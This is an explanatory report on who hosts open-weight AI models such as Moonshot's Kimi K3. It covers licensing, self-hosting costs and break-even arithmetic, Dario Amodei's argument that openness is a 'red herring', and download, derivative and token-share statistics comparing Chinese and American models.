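# Who hosts open-weight AI models, and how hosting changes the effects of releasing them

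## Open weights, inference and the ways a released model is run

An open-weight AI model is a trained model that its developer publishes as files anyone can download. Other companies can then run the model and sell access to it, customers can run it on their own machines, and programmers can modify it and build the result into new products, often without the developer's involvement. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and American companies run some of them for American customers. Businesses, governments and developers therefore have a practical interest in how far the effects of a release depend on who runs the model.

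### Weights and inference

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training as it works through vast amounts of text, until the system predicts text well. The weights hold most of what training has produced. Anyone with a copy of them and software that combines them in the right order has the model.

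Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The software splits the user's text, the prompt, into tokens, each about a short word or part of one. It combines the tokens with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In an ordinary set-up, the machine running the model holds the prompt and the answer in readable form, so its operator can keep a copy of both, or filter what goes into the model or what comes out.

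The machine may also have to be very large. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common precision, they would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights of about four bits, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. Storing weights at lower precision to save memory and cost is called quantization. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the files, the model contains 896 blocks called experts and selects 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, are active at a time. This saves much arithmetic but little memory, because the next token may need different experts and the operator has to keep them all quickly accessible.

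### Closed models, open weights and open source

Only the developer and its chosen partners hold the weights of a closed model. Customers send prompts and receive answers through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that this lets the provider monitor and control use. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, or further training on new data, but the customer never holds a copy of the resulting model. The provider can change the model, raise the price or close an account. A developer that has published its weights can still do these things on its own service, but it has no such control over the copies others have downloaded.

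Open weights also differ from open-source software. A programmer can read, change and rebuild source code, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers in that way. Rebuilding the model from scratch would take the training data and training code, which developers seldom publish. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine. For example, the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), which offers K3 on a trial service, lists as undisclosed the size of the model's training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

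*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes openness as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download under one of several kinds of licence. Here, an "open-weight" model is any model with downloadable weights, whatever its licence permits. Some licences allow almost anything, while the licence for Moonshot's K3 requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with the company first.

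Meta, the owner of Facebook, popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese laboratories began by building on it. In January 2025 the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, under the permissive MIT licence. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that R1's ability and efficiency surprised investors so much that Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any American company before it. Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent advocate of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly that June. OpenAI and Google now publish open-weight models too, but keep their most capable systems closed. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the company released the weights of an upgraded version, K3.1 Pro, in early November. Willison's *Introducing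 Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the upgrade scored 55 on the intelligence index of the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Five routes to a user

The simplest way to use a released model is to buy access from its developer, through the developer's own app or API. For the customer, this is much like using a closed model. A third-party host is another company that runs the same weights and sells access to them, usually by the token. A customer can avoid buying access to the model by self-hosting, which means renting servers from a cloud company, loading the weights and running the model for its own use. In local deployment, users run the model on their own machines, with no outside company involved. A company can also fine-tune or otherwise alter the weights to make a new model, called a derivative, and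 build it into a product whose customers may never learn which model it came from.

Hugging Face, the website where Moonshot and many other developers post their weights, is mainly a library of files, and storing a file there is not hosting in the sense used here. Partnership on AI uses the term "hosting services" more broadly, but notes that services that let users run inference directly may be able to monitor use much as application developers can.

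| Route | Who sees the prompts | Who can filter or log use | Who can switch the service off | Who receives payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Third-party host | The host | The host | The host | The host; the developer only where a licence or contract gives it a share |
| Self-hosting on rented servers | The user; the cloud company controls the machines and might gain access | The user | The user, or the cloud company by ending the rental | The cloud company |
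| Local deployment | The user | The user | The user | Whoever sold the hardware |
| Derivative in another company's product | The product's maker and any host it employs | The product's maker and any host it employs | The product's maker or its host | The product's maker, which pays its host; the developer only where a licence or contract gives it a share |

The entries describe what each party is technically able to do. What a party actually does may also depend on its promises and the law. For example, a host may promise to delete prompts unread, and a court may order it to keep them. If an application sends its customers' text to another company's API, the company running the application handles that text too. Shutting down a service doesn't shut down the model, because anyone else with a copy of the weights can keep running it.

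### Kimi K3 from its developer to other companies' products

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced that K3 was available through the company's website, its coding and office tools, and its API, and promised the weights by 27 July. K3 was in effect a closed model for its first eleven days on sale. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. API customers paid $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, giving the model a 100,000-token contract and getting 10,000 tokens back, including the reasoning it writes out before answering, would have cost 45 cents.

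Third-party hosts were ready when K3's weights came out. That day, Willison found seven providers of the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. By 30 July, customers of Microsoft's cloud could buy the model too. Microsoft handled purchasing, identity checks, billing and governance, while the hosting company Fireworks AI supplied the inference engine and computing capacity, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Because two companies share the hosting, a customer who wants to know who can read or log its prompts has to ask both. NVIDIA added K3 to its trial service on 20 August, under terms that make users responsible for adding their own guardrails.

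Self-hosting a model as large as K3 is difficult, judging by a user's deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. The user needed two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, because the 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory in one server was too little for K3. The settings name an Amazon server type and Amazon's networking hardware, which suggests the machines were rented. One free program for serving models, vLLM, ran out of memory; another, SGLang, worked after two fixes and took 13 minutes to start. A single request produced 16.8 tokens a second. With 54 requests at once, the servers produced about 147 tokens a second in total, nearly nine times as many, while the typical request took only about twice as long. This was one user's test, on older chips than the official instructions mostly assume, so it doesn't show K3's best performance. But hardware is generally used more efficiently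 when many requests share it, which is easier for a host with thousands of customers to achieve than for a firm serving only itself.

A company can instead buy its own server, so that its prompts need never leave the building. Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face lists K3 as compatible with its XE9780 server, which is fitted with NVIDIA's newer B300 chips. According to the same user, the model is meant to run on a single server with eight of these chips. Local deployment on a laptop is for far smaller models. For example, the three-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 2024, would take up 1.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, about a thousandth of K3's size.

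The best-documented case of a derivative model comes from K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.5. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a program for writing software with AI, released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. Users found traces of Kimi in it, and Cursor confirmed the connection when pressed, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained the open Kimi weights further on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in a simulation of the tools the model would have in Cursor's product. Cursor used the same method for Composer 2.5. It sells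 the result at 50 cents per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, or within subscriptions from $20 a month. Moonshot publicly approved and described the arrangement as part of an "authorized commercial partnership" with Fireworks AI, according to ChatAI's *Cursor’s Composer 2 Built on Kimi Model, Company Confirms After Backlash*, so a host was also involved. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 likewise permits others to fine-tune the model and sell what they make.

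### What "value" can mean

People who argue about whether a developer "gives away value" by publishing weights, or whether a host "captures" it, are often talking about different things.

Value capture is the share of a product's benefit that a given party receives as income, and it can be small even when the benefit is large. If a law firm pays 45 cents for a summary of a contract and saves an hour's work, the firm keeps nearly all the benefit, and the host and developer can share at most 45 cents. Price, meaning what the customer pays, has to be considered separately, because a price cut can leave customers better off and every seller poorer. Price also includes more than the rate per token. For example, a firm that hosts a model itself pays for its servers even when nobody is using them.

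Fidelity is the degree to which customers get the model they asked for, behaving as it does on the developer's own service. Two hosts that start from identical files can still differ in fidelity, for instance because one has quantized the weights further. The software around the model also affects fidelity. Moonshot trained K3 on conversations that kept its earlier reasoning, so applications have to send that reasoning back with each new turn.

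Privacy depends on who operates the machine and where it is located, because these determine who can read prompts and answers, how long they are kept and which country's authorities can demand them. A customer may also worry about what the downloaded software itself does.

Safety is harder to assign to one party, because both the operator and the developer can add safeguards against harmful use. The operator can filter content and suspend accounts, but only on its own service. The developer can change the model itself, and those changes stay in the weights unless someone trains them away. For K3.1 Pro, the November upgrade, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of the training. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a comparable version without the restriction, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches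 upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Every host that runs the published weights starts with the restricted version.

National influence is the least precise of these terms. It may mean prestige, programmers' habit of building around one country's models, or the power to cut off foreign users. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that wide adoption can extend a developer's influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. For example, an American hospital could run K3 for its staff on its own server. It would pay Moonshot nothing and send no patient records to China, but its staff would use a Chinese model in their daily work. Whether that gives anyone in China influence over the hospital depends on which of the three meanings is intended.

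## The argument that openness does not matter because someone must host the model

Few customers own a server that can run K3, so most users will pay another company to run it, as they would with a closed model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, has argued that this makes openness largely irrelevant to competition between models.

### Amodei's argument in July 2025

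Amodei made the argument in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology podcast of 30 July 2025, of which The Singju Post has a full transcript. Kantrowitz had asked about the risk that open models would become good enough for customers to take Anthropic's out and put open ones in. Amodei called open source "a red herring". When a new model comes out, he said, he asks whether it is better than Anthropic's at the things that matter, and he didn't think it mattered that DeepSeek's was open. His reasons run roughly as follows:

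1. The models in question are big, and it is hard to do inference on them.
2. Users of an open model therefore depend on someone who hosts it in the cloud, and inference costs money. When Kantrowitz began to object that an open model is free, Amodei answered, "It's not free."
3. Sellers of closed models increasingly offer, through the cloud, the things people want weights for. Amodei mentioned fine-tuning and said Anthropic was looking at ways to let customers examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text.
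4. So a model competes on how well it does the customer's tasks, and openness is "the wrong axis" on which to compare models.

He also argued that nobody can read weights as programmers read source code, so the benefit of many people improving a shared work doesn't carry over in the same way. Fortune (2025) gave this as the reason for the "red herring" remark. This argument concerns how people develop models, unlike the numbered steps, which are about buying them.

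According to Big Technology, Amodei had already made a version of this argument to the investment firm Lightspeed in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was driving down Nvidia's shares, and Lightspeed wired Anthropic $1 billion that Monday.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth depends on Amodei's unstated assumption that customers have no reason to care which companies may host a model or whether they could run it themselves.

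### Whether large models are too hard to run

K3 is a good test of the first step because it is about as large as open models get. Runpod, a company that rents out AI servers, puts the weights at 1,560.94 gigabytes. Eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips hold 1,536 gigabytes, about 25 too few for the weights alone, and the server also needs memory for the text it is processing. Eight B300s, a later chip, hold 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 740 for that text. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on one server with eight B300s, and anyone using B200s needs at least 16 of them. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on older H100 chips, which are not on the official list, but it needed 32 of them, at a cost of $64 an hour.

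K3 needs powerful hardware, but a small team can rent it. In *It's Time to Deploy*, Kummer describes running K3 on eight B300s from the cloud company Modal two days after Moonshot published the weights. Amodei's phrase "host it on the cloud" covers both renting machines like this and buying tokens from a host, which are quite different purchases. Modal sold Kummer's team time on a machine. The team chose the model and the settings, and could have taken the same files to another cloud company the next day.

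Whether this makes financial sense depends on volume. The break-even point is

**tokens needed per hour (in millions) = server cost per hour ÷ hosted price per million tokens**

Moonshot's price page, Kimi (2026), still listed K3 at $15 per million output tokens in late October. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for eight B300s, so a server would have to produce 4.8 million output tokens an hour, or 1,332 a second, for output sales at Moonshot's price to cover the rent. Kummer's team kept adding simultaneous requests until its server could go no faster, and reached 5,240 output tokens a second. The table applies the formula to Runpod's price and to three others that Kummer reports, assuming that every server with these chips could reach the same maximum.

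| Source of eight B300 chips | Price per hour | Output tokens needed per hour | Per second | Share of Kummer's measured maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare ("spot") capacity, average price in July 2026 | $25.44 | 1.7 million | 471 | 9% |
| Modal | $56.79 | 3.8 million | 1,052 | 20% |
| Runpod | $71.92 | 4.8 million | 1,332 | 25% |
| Oracle, list price | $120.00 | 8.0 million | 2,222 | 42% |

A rented server costs less per token when it is busy, because the rent is the same when the chips are idle. At full capacity, Kummer's server produced output at $3.01 per million tokens, a fifth of Moonshot's price, but at the light load of the team's own benchmark, each token cost about 14 times what Moonshot charged.

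Few firms have enough work to fill a server. The law firm that pays 45 cents to have K3 read a 100,000-token contract and write 10,000 tokens would need about 160 such contracts an hour, day and night, to justify Runpod's price. That is some 3,800 a day. The server could easily handle that load, which would use only around 30% of its capacity by Kummer's measurements, but the firm would not have enough contracts.

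The formula also leaves out several things, most of which would make self-hosting look worse. One is repeated text, for which Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million tokens. Kummer's server processed such text at about $0.35 even when full, so software agents that reread the same files at every step may never break even. The formula also omits the cost of engineers, any spare server and mistakes. With a plain configuration, Kummer's server silently stopped K3 from reasoning before it answered, and the model found 42% of the warning signs in a set of company filings, compared with 61% under the developer's recommended settings. The product is also not quite the same, since the one-server setup in Runpod's guide limits each request to 128,000 tokens, while Moonshot's API accepts about a million.

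The measured maximum also depends heavily on the set-up. Lambda, another cloud company, ran K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests in progress and got 298 output tokens a second, while processing four times as many input tokens. Moonshot would have charged about $29 for an hour of that work, or $1.81 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a much more favourable figure of 10 cents per million tokens, but this counts both input and output, so it can't be compared with Moonshot's $15 for output alone. It also assumes that the largest cloud companies get a B300 for $2.26 an hour, while Runpod's customers pay $8.99.

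Whether self-hosting breaks even depends on which hosted price it is compared with. Kummer advises running work that can wait on a self-hosted server, because only such work keeps it full. But hosts also charge less for that work. Doubleword, a third-party host, sells K3's output at $7.50 per million tokens to customers who can wait overnight. To break even against that price, a Runpod server has to run at about half of Kummer's maximum.

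Runpod, which sells K3 both by the token and by the server, recommends paying by the token for most businesses with steady, moderate traffic. For models of K3's size, Amodei's first two steps therefore describe what most customers will sensibly do, but they don't show that anyone has to do it. A firm may accept a higher bill to keep its documents on a server it controls, or to keep a version of the model that nobody can change. The steps also fail for models small enough to run on a laptop, so how widely they apply depends partly on how much of the use of open models involves models that small.

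### The same model under different hosting rules

Suppose, though, that every customer does buy tokens from a host, and that a single model's quality stays fixed while the rules about who may host it change.

If only the developer may host a model, customers cannot get it from another company. Moonshot's K3 was in this position for its first eleven days, when Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and no other company could serve the people it turned away. The developer can also retire the model. OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on 11 December 2026. A business that has tested its software with GPT-5 must test it again with a replacement, even if the replacement is better. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but whether to offer it is OpenAI's decision.

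A government can also shut off a single host. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Fable 5 was back in use by early August, judging by the recent articles listed in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A similar order could also bind American hosts of an open model, but it couldn't disable copies that people in other countries already had.

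If one rival also hosts the model, customers can switch when the developer raises its price or has an outage, and still get the same quality of answer. How well this protects them depends on the rival's rights. Amazon sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, for example, but Anthropic decides which models to supply. If the developer can cancel the rival's permission, the rival is little help when the developer wants to retire a model, but a rival with a permanent licence could keep an old model going for as long as enough customers paid. Either way, customers still have to send their text to one of two companies, and the two may well charge similar prices.

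If anyone may host the model, companies can compete by offering terms that the developer doesn't, such as Doubleword's overnight discount. CoreWeave offers a service between hosting and server rental. Customers upload K3's weights, and CoreWeave runs them behind a gateway that no other customer shares and charges for chip time instead of tokens. Large buyers also gain bargaining power, even if they never self-host. A company with enough steady work to keep a quarter of a Runpod server busy has a credible alternative to paying $15 per million tokens. Smaller buyers lack that alternative, and the price may not fall for them. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, most other hosts charged exactly what it did. Customers also have to judge hosts they may know little about.

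K3 falls between the last two cases. Interconnected explains that K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to reach an agreement with Moonshot if they have more than $20 million in annual revenue, which includes almost every established cloud company. Companies that run K3 for their own purposes need no agreement. Moonshot can therefore influence which large companies host the model, but it has much less influence over customers who run it themselves.

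The customer's position changes a good deal even when quality stays fixed, so quality can't be the only thing that matters to customers, though it may still matter most. Amodei could accept every difference between these cases and reply that a business will put up with a single supplier if that supplier's model is clearly better at the work the business needs done. That is a claim about how customers trade quality against control, and the fact that someone has to host the model doesn't support it.

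### What fine-tuning services offer and what the weights allow

Amodei's third step would make closed models more like open ones by giving their customers most of what they could do with the weights. A customer of a fine-tuning service typically uploads examples of the behaviour it wants, and the seller trains and runs a private version of the model.

In 2025 Amodei said such offers were growing. Since then, fine-tuning of the best-known closed models has become harder to buy. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service for what was then Anthropic's smallest model, and described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Shankaran, founder of the software company CallSphere, wrote in 2026 that this was still the only supported route. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning programme. It stopped accepting new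 organisations in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base models.

Amazon, meanwhile, has been adding open models to its managed service. In February 2026 its cloud division, AWS, announced a tool that trains OpenAI's open-weight models and Alibaba's Qwen by scoring several possible responses to each prompt. AWS also lets customers fine-tune several of Amazon's own closed Nova models, but they no longer have to choose a closed model to get the convenience of managed fine-tuning.

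| What a customer may want to do | Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Weights in hand |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model on its own examples | Only the models and methods on offer | Any method it can afford |
| Keep the trained version | Until the seller retires the base model | Indefinitely |
| Move the trained version to another host | Only if the seller arranges it | Yes, within the licence |
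| Read or alter activations | Only with tools the seller supplies | Yes |
| Change the serving software or numerical precision | Only among the seller's options | Yes |
| Train away the built-in safeguards | The seller can refuse the job | Yes, whatever the licence says |

Access to activations has practical uses beyond research. The company Inferact trained a small helper model that uses K3's activations to draft several tokens ahead. K3 then checks the draft in a single pass, and when the guesses are good, it produces several tokens in the time it would otherwise take to produce one. On 16 NVIDIA GB300 chips, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second, according to vLLM. The gain was larger in coding, where K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step, than in creative writing, where it accepted about 2.6. Inferact published the helper, so any host can use it. With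 a closed model, only the developer or a partner with access to its internals could have built one in this way.

Amodei makes a separate point about shared improvement. He is right that nobody reads the weights and corrects them line by line, but the software that runs the weights is ordinary code, and people do improve it. Moonshot released code for part of K3's calculations, vLLM's programmers adapted it for more kinds of chip, and an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made it faster on H100s. Within a day, the vLLM team had tested those changes on newer chips and begun building on them.

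His third step is stronger for customers who never hold the weights. Runpod offers fine-tuning of K3 only on a dedicated server, not on its shared service. A customer who buys K3 by the token there can modify the model less than a customer of a closed model with a good fine-tuning service. The K3 customer can still leave and use the same model elsewhere, but the value of that option depends on whether the customer could ever afford to use it.

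### Amodei's position in July 2026

A year after the podcast, Amodei wrote about open weights in response to reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued against restricting open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights.

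Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities "are a public good" and cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers more control. But he thought open weights might carry a higher risk of misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, because guardrails are very difficult to apply, use is very difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The signatories had conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They disagreed with him about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, a question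 he wanted to settle by testing.

Amodei said in 2025 that an open model isn't free and in 2026 that it is a public good. The two statements agree on cost, because the first was about inference and the second was about the weights. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Published weights nearly fit that definition, but the chips that run them don't, because a chip busy with one customer's request has less capacity for the next.

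The two statements are harder to reconcile on competition. If open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, customers have reason to ask about openness and closed companies have reason to worry about it. A narrow reading of the 2025 remark could resolve the conflict. Amodei was answering a question about threats to Anthropic's business, and he referred to models that are good at "the tasks that we do". The "some use cases" in the 2026 statement could be cheaper, simpler work that Anthropic doesn't much depend on. This reading is consistent, but it turns a general claim about AI into a claim about one company's customers in 2025.

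Amodei could hold both the warning about misuse and his view of Anthropic's competitors, because they concern different kinds of value. But the warning requires exceptions to the premise that someone must host the model. If everyone who used an open model had to buy tokens from a host, hosts could filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, much as Anthropic can. Released weights are hard to monitor because some people can run them without a host. The break-even calculation wouldn't deter someone avoiding oversight, who isn't trying to beat $15 per million tokens. Ten hours on Runpod's server would cost about $720, although Runpod could end the rental if it learned what the customer was doing. How often people misuse open models this way is an empirical question, but the possibility shows that using a host is the economical choice for ordinary customers rather than a requirement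 for everyone.

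## How widely open models are used, and where they run

How far Amodei's argument about hosting applies depends on which open models people use. Nobody has a full count of that use, because each host sees only its own customers' traffic and outsiders cannot see what a company runs on its own servers. Researchers therefore rely on four partial measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
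|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files on Hugging Face | Copies obtained elsewhere, and everything that happens after the download |
| Derivatives | Public models whose makers name the model they started from | Private fine-tuned models, and whether anyone uses the public ones |
| Marketplace tokens | Text that a marketplace such as OpenRouter passes between customers and hosts | Purchases made directly from a host or developer, and all self-hosting |
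| Known deployments | Companies and governments that have disclosed which model they use | Everyone who hasn't, and often the volume of use and the name of the host |

### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Hugging Face supplied monthly download figures for the leading developers back to November 2023, and Lambert and Brand have recorded every model's download total daily since July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. A year earlier, American models were ahead of Chinese models, with 177 million downloads to 97 million.

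The Chinese lead in downloads comes mostly from one company, Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. The other Chinese developers together have about 208 million, less than half the 476 million of Meta's Llama.

These figures count every request for a model's files on Hugging Face as a download, whether or not anyone then runs the model. For example, an automatic test for vLLM fetches a small, old model called OPT-125M, which raises that model's count although hardly anyone uses it. Conversely, a company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers. The single server that Kummer's team rented could generate about 450 million output tokens a day from one download of K3. Lambert, in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

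*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) uses a cleaner version of the same data, Hugging Face's internal logs, which count at most one download per user, per model, per day. By that count, 851,000 models of all kinds had 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The public counter gives much higher figures. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), it showed 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026 for a single small model from 2022 or earlier, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. That model converts text into numbers for search engines, and many of the downloads probably come from programs that fetch it again whenever they start.

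The cleaner data also show a narrower Chinese lead. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and those from American organisations had 15.8%. More than half of downloads were of models from individuals and international online groups, many of which repackage models that companies have trained. These figures include image and speech models, and they stop just as Chinese language models were pulling ahead in Lambert and Brand's count, so the two studies don't contradict each other, though they give very different impressions of how far ahead China is.

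Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributed 41% of the past year's downloads to Chinese models, the largest share of any country. Its summer report, published on 14 August, used the public counter again. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) cites the summer report for 418 million downloads of Google's models so far that year and 227 million of Meta's. The source of Rai's figure for Qwen, more than 3 billion downloads in six months, is less clear, since the article draws partly on a statement from Alibaba. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives about two billion for January to August. Qwen is far ahead on either figure, but the two differ by about a billion downloads, a large discrepancy in a statistic that people use to measure national influence.

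### Derivatives

Derivatives are better evidence of use than downloads, because making one takes some work. Lambert and Brand count a model as a derivative if its page names one of their tracked models as its base and it has more than five downloads. They exclude copies that only repackage a model for local use. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while the European share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Qwen alone accounted for 69% in February, which was unusually high, but its share had been at least 40% since May 2025.

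Counts of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen depend heavily on the definition used. Hugging Face's spring report counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. The summer report counted 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba told Bloomberg the same month that there were more than 300,000. The autumn report, published on 30 November, counted more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary.

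Most of the models behind such totals get little use. About 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to The AI Wire's report on the summer analysis. The totals also omit some of the most valuable derivatives because their makers keep the weights private, as Cursor does with the coding model it built on Kimi.

### Tokens served through a marketplace

OpenRouter can measure how much text a model processes, which is much closer to what most people mean by use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the marketplace. The team could see which model a customer chose, which company ran it and how many tokens went in and out, but not the text. Most of the results cover the 13 months to the end of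 November 2025.

Open models processed about a third of the tokens by the end of that period. Over the whole year, Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens and other open models 13.7%, while closed models from outside China averaged 70%. The share processed by Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

Lambert and Brand also use OpenRouter data, but OpenRouter gave them figures only for the ten most used open models each month. Chinese models had 72.7% of those models' tokens in January 2026. This share looks far larger, but the total excludes closed models. If open models still had about a third of OpenRouter's traffic that month, 72.7% of that third would be roughly 24% of all OpenRouter tokens. People who quote a "Chinese share" may mean any of the following.

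| Chinese share | Share of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Downloads of new models of every kind, with repeated requests removed | Year to August 2025 | Longpre and colleagues |
| 41% | Downloads on Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | Hugging Face |
| 56% | Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| 70% | New derivatives of those language models | February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
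| 73% | Tokens of the ten most used open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| 13% | All tokens on OpenRouter, for open and closed models | Average, November 2024 to November 2025 | Aubakirova and colleagues |

Only the last row includes closed models, and it covers a single marketplace, OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues consider OpenRouter's traffic representative of how people use language models, because it is large and more than half comes from outside the United States. Longpre and colleagues looked into using the same data but decided against it, arguing that OpenRouter's users and choice of models are limited and that its figures overrepresent models customers can't easily buy elsewhere. Their objection is persuasive, because a company comparing eight hosts of a DeepSeek model has much more reason to use a marketplace than one that has settled on Claude or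 GPT. Open models' one-third share on OpenRouter is therefore probably higher than their share of AI use as a whole.

Vercel, a cloud company popular with web developers, runs a second marketplace-like service that passes AI requests on to many models. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of those requests in June 2026. This is similar to the first service's result, probably for the same reason. The same article reports that the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese organisations, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in seventh place. Such a ranking is possible even when closed models process most of the text, if customers spread their closed-model use over many versions.

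These shares group tokens by the developer's country, so they don't show where the models ran. A request for a DeepSeek model counts as Chinese whether DeepSeek answered it in China or an American host answered it in Virginia. For a customer worried about privacy, where the model ran matters more than the developer's country.

### Small models on users' machines, large ones on hosts

About 75% of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a third were of models with 7 to 9 billion, which fit on an ordinary laptop when quantized. Hugging Face's summer report covers every kind of model, including the tiny ones used in search engines, and shows an even larger share for small models. Among models whose size is known, those with under a billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads, according to theCUBE Research, and those above 100 billion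 had about 1%.

Download counts overstate the importance of small models because automated tests tend to use them and developers release far more of them. Hugging Face's spring report tried to correct for the number of releases by comparing only the top ten models in each size range. Within those groups, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion.

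Ranking the companies by tokens processed gives almost the opposite result from ranking them by downloads. Qwen had 942 million downloads in March 2026, against DeepSeek's 128 million two months earlier. But on OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025 and Qwen's processed 5.6 trillion. Qwen has 44% of all downloads of models below 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek has 47% of those above 250 billion. People can download a small Qwen model and run it themselves without appearing in OpenRouter's records, but those who want DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, will usually buy tokens from a host that has already downloaded it.

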